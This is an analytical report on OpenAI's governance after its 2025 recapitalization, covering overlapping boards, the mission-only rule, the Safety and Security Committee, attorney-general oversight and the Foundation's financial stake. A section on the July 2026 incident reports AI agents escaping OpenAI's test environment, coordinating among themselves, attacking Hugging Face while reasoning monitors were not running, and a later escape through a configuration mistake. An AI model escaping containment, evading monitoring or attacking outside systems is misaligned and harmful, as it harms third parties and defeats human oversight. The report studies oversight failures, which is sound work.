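The rules work worst when the Foundation and the company disagree, because mostly the same people direct both. Suppose OpenAI Group's directors vote five to four to lobby hard against a new AI law. Not for Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of a decision where profit and the mission could conflict but the mission-only rule doesn't explicitly apply. The five may have acted properly as company directors if they weighed the law's cost to shareholders against its benefits to the public.

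The same nine people then meet as directors of the Foundation, along with Kolter and Christiano. In this role only the mission counts, and it may well be a reason to support the law. The Foundation can't veto the lobbying, so its only formal remedy is to replace some of the five who won the first vote. If the four who lost want to do that, and Kolter and Christiano agree, they have six of the eleven votes, a majority.

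In May 2026 the same manoeuvre would have failed. The company's board had seven members, so three dissenters and Kolter would only have tied the vote, four to four. Christiano's seat therefore matters more than it appears to when the company's board is closely divided, but very little when all nine company directors agree. Kolter and Christiano would then need four of them to change their minds between one meeting and the next, and to dismiss colleagues for a decision they had just supported.

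Directors in this position may legally have to do that. In practice, they would probably settle the disagreement before a vote, and outsiders would never learn of it.

### The argument over overlapping boards

OpenAI says it puts the same people on both boards so that the mission and commercial success "advance together", and to avoid "fragmented governance". The second reason has some force, because the board of November 2023 depended heavily on the chief executive for information. Directors who also run the company's board see budgets, contracts and product plans as they develop. They can raise an objection while it's still easy to act on, and staff and investors are less likely to treat them as outsiders.

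Two separate boards could also fight each other. If the Foundation kept replacing directors while the company's board was negotiating with suppliers or raising money, OpenAI would be hard to run, and the mission wouldn't obviously gain.

Not for Private Gain replied that the power to hire and fire directors is strong only if the people who hold it are loyal solely to the mission. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, it said, the power becomes "effectively meaningless". The group doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. They would have to remember, for each decision, which organisation they were acting for and whose interests counted.

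The agreements try to deal with this through annual training for anyone on both boards. The memorandum says the training is to ensure that directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That describes the Foundation's board well, but on most questions the company's directors do have to consider other interests, so the clause glosses over the very conflict it is supposed to address. The trainers will be outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. (The memorandum has a similar oddity at the end. The person who signed it for the nonprofit was a lawyer at OpenAI OpCo, one of the businesses the nonprofit controls.)

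OpenAI's own arrangements give the critics an even better argument. Kolter and Christiano can observe the company's board without voting on it. If that keeps them well enough informed to oversee safety, which is about the most technical job the Foundation has, it should work for other directors too. The need to stay informed is a good reason to let Foundation directors into the company's board meetings, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them need to vote there. OpenAI could instead give a majority of the Foundation's board seats to people who aren't company directors and let them all observe the company's board, so that they would know what the company was doing without ever having to judge their own decisions.

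The Foundation's directors also need staff, and the memorandum is surprisingly generous about this. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to employees, research and AI models without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. Yet in September 2026 Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full time on overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor, its chair, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have been describing its whole role, but the phrase is uncomfortable because it leaves out the Foundation's main power, which is control of OpenAI.

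Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, compared the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) and argued, more bleakly, that all three end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, whatever their legal form. That is a bit too strong for OpenAI, because its Safety and Security Committee has formally asked for delays to two models and apparently got them. But that committee has unusual powers and a chair who isn't on the company's board. There is no public example since October 2025 of the Foundation using its general powers to overrule the company on anything else.

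### What the attorneys general can still do

The attorneys general can still act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty, for example by keeping company directors who undermine the mission. They can now also enforce the specific promises in the agreements, which is usually easier than proving that a board acted disloyally.

Not for Private Gain thought that oversight might therefore increase in practice, even though the attorneys general can now oversee less of the business through the Foundation. Under the old structure, they could investigate if they chose to. Now senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year. What happens at these meetings is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are serious. The California memorandum also ends if both parties agree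 in writing, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it.

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This was the main thing the public was supposed to get, and it was a real concession, because Delaware law doesn't require public benefit corporations to publish one. No report had appeared by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared since, although the first anniversary of the recapitalization passed on 28 October. The memorandum doesn't set a date, so OpenAI could argue that the first year's report can come out some time after the year ends, but that argument will get weaker with each month.

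Not for Private Gain called for the report to cover how directors manage their two roles, whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, and how the company decides who is independent. OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a few pages. Without the answers, outsiders can't easily judge whether the Foundation is using the control it holds.

When the agreements took effect, California Attorney General Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026, he sued both OpenAI Group and the Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and centres on the attack on Hugging Face.

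Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could use against any business. He is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Those laws make sense if he wants quick results, because he doesn't have to prove that the Foundation's directors betrayed their mission. But as a result, the first big public test of his oversight doesn't depend on the special duties he negotiated.

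Despite the regular meetings, the complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting Bonta's investigation and of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

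## Who decides on safety

Two arrangements are meant to keep shareholders' financial interests from influencing OpenAI's safety decisions. The mission-only rule limits what the company's directors can consider, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them. Both work only if someone recognises a safety decision in time. OpenAI failed to do so in the summer of 2026.

### The mission-only rule

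Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware law allows to limit the board's usual freedom to manage the company as it sees fit.

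Suppose that releasing a model in March instead of June would earn OpenAI an extra $2 billion, but testers have found a small chance that the model would help criminals attack hospitals. Directors of a public benefit corporation could ordinarily give the $2 billion whatever weight they thought reasonable, but the mission-only rule requires them to ignore it and ask whether a March release is better for humanity.

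The directors might still choose to release in March. Three more months of use could do a lot of good, or a less careful rival might be about to release something similar. A director could also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay at the cutting edge, as its Charter requires. The rule excludes shareholders' gains as a reason, but it doesn't obviously exclude money as a means to the mission. That loophole is large because OpenAI has justified its fundraising by the mission since 2019.

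The rule also governs the directors' reasons, not how careful they are. A board that thought only of humanity but checked nothing would comply, though it would probably breach its duty of care. In September 2026 Not for Private Gain marked OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of its safety incidents that year. But safety incidents are evidence of poor safeguards and don't show that the directors put shareholders first. Proving that would require minutes, messages or testimony about their reasons.

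### What counts as a safety issue

The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the committee's members do in that role. This is somewhat circular, and OpenAI hasn't published the document that gives the committee its authority. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, takes a broad view of its scope. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), but about "the entire swath" of issues that widely used AI systems raise.

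It's also unclear who settles disagreements over what counts as a safety issue. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what staff and resources it needs, but the memorandum has no such provision for this question. The company's directors will presumably decide first, and a narrow definition of safety leaves them more freedom.

**A model release.** This is the clearest case. The mission-only rule applies, and the committee can halt the release.

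The committee oversees safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment, so it can review how OpenAI secures a training run. It is less certain that the committee can stop a run, which matters because a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. The memorandum lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that halting a release is the most the committee can demand, while the committee could answer that pausing a run is also a safeguard. The answer may be in the unpublished contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

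The committee's remit is about models and doesn't seem to include lobbying. The rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying either, but it applies to safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and some lobbying plainly concerns safety. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the July incident to ask for a stronger AI safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. If asking for such a law is a safety issue, opposing one should be too. A conscientious director could reasonably apply the rule to both, but outsiders would struggle to make the board do so.

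A military contract involves two decisions. The first is which model the armed forces get, for which uses and with what safeguards. That is a question about deployment, so the committee has a good claim to review it. The second is whether OpenAI should supply the military at all, which looks more like an ordinary business decision. In practice the contract may settle both at once, and if the committee sees it only after it is signed, the uses may already be fixed. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain was still asking whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

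### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee began before the restructuring as an advisory body that made recommendations to the board and spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Kolter. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety and on making models robust, as OpenAI (2024) noted when he joined the board.

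The Decoder listed three other members at the time: Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026. Every member except Christiano and Kolter must also sit on the company's board.

That overlap is less of a problem for safety than for other matters, because directors have the same safety duty on both boards, at least on paper. Directors' private interests are a separate problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on documents from the Musk trial, reported that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman hold equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider such interests, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its conflict-of-interest policy deals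 with them.

OpenAI's management decides on safeguards, and the committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, which management accepts or rejects.

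The memorandum confirms that the committee may also go beyond the framework, by requiring safeguards or halting a release even where OpenAI's thresholds would allow it. This is probably the committee's most valuable power, because the company's own staff write the thresholds, which cover only the risks that somebody thought of in advance.

Three documents that would show how far these powers go are not public:

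- The Foundation board's written consent of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority.
- A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee its right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The Support and Services Agreement covers the staff and resources that the company must provide.

The memorandum describes the committee's right as "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". Outsiders don't know what that practice was. The right is strong if the committee used to approve every major release, but could be weak if it mostly received briefings. Unlike the public, California can check the committee's powers, because OpenAI must give the state's attorney general the contract and any material amendments to it, and notify the office before making material changes to the committee's authority.

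### When the committee has used its powers

Kolter gave the best evidence when he testified in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. Not for Private Gain quoted him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also delayed the model. He said there was no pushback.

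This is evidence of effective control. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board couldn't enforce its biggest decision, but in this case the company waited when a committee of the same nonprofit asked it to. The testimony also helps explain how this power works, since a committee that has to approve a release can delay it without a confrontation, just by saying that it doesn't yet know enough.

The evidence is limited, though. Kolter spoke of requests, and there is no public example of the committee ordering the company to do something it had refused to do. It isn't clear which models were delayed, for how long, or whether the delays came before or after the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything burdensome.

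### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face by models that had left OpenAI's test environment lasted about two and a half days. It involved hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Not for Private Gain pieced together the main dates from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- **May:** Staff notice that agents working on separate tasks are in contact with each other, but don't grasp what it means.
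- **27 June:** Staff responding to suspicious activity trace it to a test of the models. They advise that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashes an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack, which it has also reported to the police.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

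OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. It later acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on certain training runs and on models that staff were using, because it considered these the riskiest.

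The decisions to let the tests continue and then to resume them were clearly safety decisions. Not for Private Gain argued that the restructuring agreements cover exactly this type of decision. The agreements do cover safety decisions, but the mission-only rule binds directors, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, employees made these decisions. An engineer who decides to restart a test may never have heard of the rule, which can influence that engineer only through the policies that directors adopt.

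The committee's mandate fits the incident better, since it oversees the company's safety "processes and practices", and OpenAI's failures were mostly in those areas. The company had left some risky tests unmonitored, and it apparently had no rule requiring staff to stop when they saw agents behaving strangely. To prevent this, the committee would have needed to ask which tests were unmonitored some months before the weekend of the attack.

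There is no public account of whether the committee asked, what it knew about the warning signs in May and June, or whether it had a say in the decision to resume testing. Its right to information may not have helped. The memorandum entitles Kolter to whatever the company's board receives about safety, so if managers didn't tell the board, they had no duty under that clause to tell him. The committee could still have asked staff directly, but it would have needed to know there was something to ask about.

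The committee did get a role after the incident. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company was reviewing what had happened with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee was therefore overseeing an inquiry that should also have covered whether the committee had done its job. OpenAI published a technical report in late August.

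### What California's investigation has produced

California Attorney General Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI by early September. In his November complaint, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages don't explain what counts as losing control, so the figure may include some minor episodes. But the complaint also lists other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on a foreign government's database of health information.

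Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, deliberately removed protections from them for testing, and then ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes the suit. The dates above give considerable support to the claim that OpenAI missed signs, but establishing why it missed them will require evidence from inside the company.

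A court finding that speed was the reason would be awkward for the Foundation too. Not for Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that the attorneys general can act against the Foundation's directors if the committee fails, for commercial reasons, to require adequate safeguards. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the lawsuit may also reveal for the first time what the committee was told and when.

Like Bonta, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is asking questions. In October it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests. This supports OpenAI's argument that its competitors share the problem, although Not for Private Gain called OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The argument is also a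 weaker excuse for OpenAI than for the others, because OpenAI told two attorneys general that its structure would make it put safety first.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response was substantive. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet from its research computers, and then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI resumed that run on 28 August.

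OpenAI also extended its monitoring to the kind of tests that had gone unwatched, and said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes stopping the default, in place of the kind of judgement staff made on 27 June. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, a considerable amount for a company so short of it.

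In late September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they were not yet a requirement.

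Containment soon failed again when a research model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI detected the failure itself, through its new monitoring, and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. It had also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these reviews, which fill much of the gap that the July incident exposed because they begin well before a release.

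OpenAI has been slower to update its written rules. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, but it still hadn't updated the framework. Not for Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards just as it needed them. The framework also doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release against its thresholds.

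OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives California some leverage, because OpenAI can face penalties under state law if it breaks the framework. But the framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to the public, and only some risks from models it uses internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so they were outside its main focus.

Meanwhile OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups. *OpenAI Report Card* places this just before the July incident, while OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places it afterwards. The change leaves the committee with no single team to question about this work, though moving the work needn't weaken it and may bring it closer to the people training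 the models.

### Whether part-time directors can oversee this

Almost all these changes seem to have come from the company. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention the committee, and under the November arrangements, disagreements about whether to disclose an incident go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The committee may have insisted on some of the changes in private, but OpenAI would then have had good reason to say so, since its critics were asking.

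Not for Private Gain doubts that a handful of part-time directors with no known staff of their own can oversee a company like OpenAI. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". In OpenAI's view, the company's safety teams do the safety work, and the committee checks the important decisions.

That argument has some merit. Part-time directors also oversee banks and power companies, and nobody expects them to monitor daily operations. No committee could have responded to an alert within 30 minutes, and a second safety organisation inside the Foundation might mostly duplicate the first. Kolter and Christiano also know far more about AI safety than most directors know about their own companies' technical risks.

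But a bank's directors don't rely only on what managers tell them, because they have external auditors and usually an internal audit team that reports to them. The committee has no known equivalent. It is well placed to judge model releases, the subject of Kolter's testimony, because the company has to bring each one to it with evidence. But nobody needs its permission to run a test in a research environment, so it could easily miss one going wrong, as happened in the July incident. The critics' charge is therefore only partly right about releases, but it looks strong about what happens before them.

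The Foundation also bears some responsibility for the shortage of staff. The relevant clause of the memorandum only obliges the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably asks for, although *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The Foundation could ask for a few engineers to inspect research environments and report only to Kolter, and the company would have little ground to refuse. There is no public sign that the Foundation has made such a request.

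## The nonprofit's share of the money

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to all profits left after investors and employees had received the most their contracts allowed. In October 2025, it exchanged that right for ordinary shares and a warrant. Whether this was a good trade depends mostly on how much investors and employees could have received first, which OpenAI has never published.

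### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a cap on its investors' returns. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch explained that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion.

If someone invests an amount *I* with a cap of *m* times, and the investment returns *R*:

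- The investor gets *R* or *m* × *I*, whichever is smaller.
- The nonprofit gets *R* − *m* × *I*, or nothing if that is negative.

An investor who put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, would have kept all of a $600 million return. A $3 billion return would have given the investor $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion.

Very few investments return a hundred times the money, so this cap would cost investors something only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI expected to become that valuable if it built AGI. It wrote in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees, and that it wanted most of the value to benefit everyone. The cap served as insurance against a few shareholders keeping most of the gains from AGI. If OpenAI became successful but not extraordinarily valuable, the nonprofit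 would get little beyond the return on its own equity stake, reportedly about 2%.

### What later investors could earn

The hundredfold cap applied only to the first round, which included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress, because later investors would be taking less risk. By 2021 Altman was saying the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

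Microsoft was not part of the first round either, as Fortune reported in 2019. Its caps are the best documented, thanks to Musk's lawsuit. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a dossier that cites a court order in the case, gives these figures:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
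| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

The sixfold cap of March 2021 fits Altman's remark. At the trial, the jury saw a Microsoft memo from January 2023 that mentioned a return of $92 billion, a figure that got a lot of attention. The three caps add up to exactly $92 billion, so the figure was probably the most Microsoft could get, whatever Microsoft actually expected. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* called it a projection, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target.

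The caps were also due to rise. Press reports in 2023 said they would increase by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI didn't acknowledge this, but the Microsoft memo later turned out to contain the same increase. It's unclear how much of Microsoft's money it covered. The Next Web applied it to the whole $92 billion and Ithildin only to the $60 billion from 2023. If the increases compound, the cap would double about every four years, and even the smaller sum would reach about $370 billion after ten years. A cap rising that fast would do little to limit an investor's returns unless the company paid the investor off early.

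Ithildin puts the total cap for all investors in the partnership at "north of $250 billion". That could mean $260 billion or much more, and the figure may not include later rounds or the yearly increases.

### What replaced the cap

The nonprofit's stake was reported as $30 billion in January 2025. In September, Taylor (2025) promised a stake of more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*. When the recapitalization closed in October, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

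The Foundation also received a warrant. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above the set level when the warrant expires in 2040, the more shares the Foundation gets.

The warrant would start to pay at a company value of roughly $5 trillion, ten times the 2025 value of $500 billion, if OpenAI never issued another share. In practice the threshold is higher, because it depends on the share price. If OpenAI increased the number of shares by a fifth, the company would have to be worth $6 trillion for each share to reach ten times its 2025 price.

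OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 valued its rights to OpenAI shares at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The standard formula for pricing options gives a rough estimate of the warrant's size from that value and an assumption about volatility, or how much the share price will swing. With an interest rate of 4%, $26.8 billion implies a warrant over about 13% of the company's shares if volatility is 50% a year, 23% if it is 40%, and 8% if it is 70%. The Foundation's valuers may have used quite different assumptions, but the warrant is probably smaller than the stake it comes with.

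### Which arrangement pays more

If the caps totaled *C* and OpenAI ends up worth *V*, the nonprofit would have received about *V* − *C* under the old arrangement, or almost nothing if *V* was below *C*. Under the new one, it has 26% of *V* plus whatever the warrant yields.

The table compares the two at a modest, a large and an extreme company value, under two assumptions about the caps. The lower is the $250 billion from the court case. The higher, $2 trillion, is only an illustration, but $250 billion growing at 20% a year would reach it in under 12 years. None of the figures account for new shares.

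| OpenAI's value | Old right, if caps total $250 billion | Old right, if caps total $2 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $52 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.75 trillion | Almost nothing | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19.75 trillion | $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement at $200 billion and worse at $20 trillion, whichever assumption is used. At $2 trillion, the old right could have been worth more than three times as much as the new stake or close to zero, and nobody can tell which without knowing the caps.

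In the extreme case, where the company is worth $20 trillion, the warrant would still leave the Foundation with far less than the $18 trillion it would have had under the higher caps. If the warrant covers 13% of the shares, the Foundation would have about $6.5 trillion in total, after allowing for the extra shares. To reach $18 trillion, it would need to own 90% of the company, so the warrant would have to produce more than six new shares for every existing share. It is hard to imagine the other shareholders agreeing to that.

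The old right is worth more than the 26% stake when *V* − *C* is greater than 0.26*V*, or when the company is worth more than about 1.35 times the total of the caps. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, the two were worth the same if the caps totaled $370 billion. If the caps totaled $250 billion, the nonprofit exchanged a claim to half the company for a 26% stake.

This is a simplification, since caps limit what investors receive over many years and a valuation is a price today. Treating the old right as an instant payout also slightly understates its value, because the nonprofit stood to gain from any growth above the caps and lost nothing further if the company ended up below them.

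### Whether it was a fair exchange

OpenAI's main argument is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. Taylor wrote that it "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old arrangement, it would have had to wait until OpenAI had paid its investors tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which might take decades for a company that spends far more than it earns. The Foundation can sell shares, or borrow against them, much sooner. If AGI is close, money to prepare for it is more useful before it arrives.

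Under the profit caps, new investment would also have increased the amount investors could collect before the nonprofit. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, as Blockport's *Nadella* notes. With a sixfold cap, that money alone would have put another $732 billion ahead of the nonprofit's claim. The actual caps might have been lower, but repeated fundraising on this scale can make a right to whatever remains worth very little. New investment reduces the Foundation's percentage stake, but it doesn't move the Foundation's shares behind other investors' claims.

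The nonprofit's stake grows in proportion to the company, with no ceiling, as OpenAI also stresses. The old right had no ceiling either. The shares added a decent payout if OpenAI does only moderately well.

Critics think the nonprofit sold too cheaply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held "the bulk of the profit interests" in a company worth well over $500 billion. He thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The arithmetic above shows how he could be right. With caps of $250 billion, half of a $500 billion company already belonged to the nonprofit, even without counting growth or the value of control.

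Microsoft's side of the deal supports him. Its 27% stake was worth about $135 billion when the recapitalization closed, compared with a cap of $92 billion on its investments up to 2023. Even if the $750 million it added in late 2024 also had a sixfold cap, and the total cap had already risen by 20%, that cap would have been about $116 billion. Microsoft therefore swapped a limited claim on future profits for stock that was already worth more than the limit. The companies changed other terms at the same time, so this wasn't a straight swap. Still, profits above Microsoft's cap would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit, and it's difficult to see who else paid for Microsoft's gain.

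The larger complaint is that the nonprofit gave up its claim to the extreme gains. In 2019 OpenAI wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, but the nonprofit's 26% share is less than half. OpenAI could answer that it was counting more than money, and that customers get much of the value. Altman's reason for dropping the cap was that one laboratory no longer looked likely to dominate AGI. If he was right, extreme gains are unlikely and the nonprofit didn't lose much by giving them up, but investors wouldn't have lost much by leaving them with the nonprofit either.

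Not for Private Gain sensibly proposed comparing the stake and the warrant with what the old rights would have been worth under the financial projections OpenAI gave its investors. The group doubted that the Foundation had received equal value. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the caps and the warrant's terms, but it says only that independent financial advisers advised the board and that the directors approved the terms unanimously.

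Not for Private Gain also warned that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, which might bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. I think this criticism is weaker than the others. By OpenAI's account, the payoff depends on the share price in 2040, so a tenfold rise by 2030 earns nothing extra, and a disaster in 2035 could wipe out the payoff. A tenfold rise over 15 years takes growth of about 17% a year. The old right arguably rewarded speed more, because every year of delay raised the investors' caps.

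The Foundation does gain more from both its warrant and its shares if the company grows, though. A committee member deciding whether to delay a model might consider that a richer Foundation could do more to cure diseases. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it may not prevent this reasoning, because the Foundation has to spend its money on the mission.

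### What the stake is worth now

The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to the tax filing, which became public in early December 2026. The equity was worth $140.2 billion, and the rights to shares were worth the other $26.8 billion. This makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

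The dollar value has risen since then, but the percentage has almost certainly fallen. If the Foundation bought no new shares in the March 2026 round, which took OpenAI's valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion, its 26% shrank to 26% × 730 ÷ 852, or about 22%. That stake is still worth about $190 billion, close to the nearly $200 billion that Not for Private Gain gave in September. Articles that still quote 26% are probably using the figure from when the recapitalization closed. The March round also raised the company value at which the warrant starts to pay from $5 trillion to about $5.8 trillion.

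If the new investors paid a fair price, the Foundation's shares are worth as much as before this dilution, because it owns a smaller part of a company with $122 billion more in cash. But it now has a smaller share of the votes and of any later growth. A listing would probably dilute it again.

OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, and Not for Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI hasn't said where its own 5% would come from. At a valuation of $852 billion, the shares would be worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all its shareholders would split the cost, and the Foundation's part would be under $10 billion. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, it would lose the full $43 billion, more than a fifth of its stake, and Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing.

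Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, which has yet to list, so a bad year at the company would hurt the Foundation more than it would a charity with other assets. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections.

### What the Foundation has given away

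The nonprofit had $14.7 million in assets at the end of 2024 and made 22 grants that year worth $7.6 million, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*. The asset figure clearly didn't include a realistic value for its rights in the for-profit arm. In its tax return for that year, OpenAI reported one employee and $4,433 in donations. Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that he wasn't aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and couldn't name a grant it had made.

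When it recapitalized, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to two areas. The first is health and curing diseases, including open health datasets and funding for scientists. The second is "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI, much as cybersecurity protects internet users. OpenAI set no deadline for spending the money.

In 2025 the Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of it seems to have been a single batch of $40.5 million for 208 US nonprofits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described them as working on things like technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. These may be good causes, but they have little to do with curing diseases or AI resilience. The total was about one four-thousandth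 of what the Foundation owned at year's end, although it had owned its new shares for only two months.

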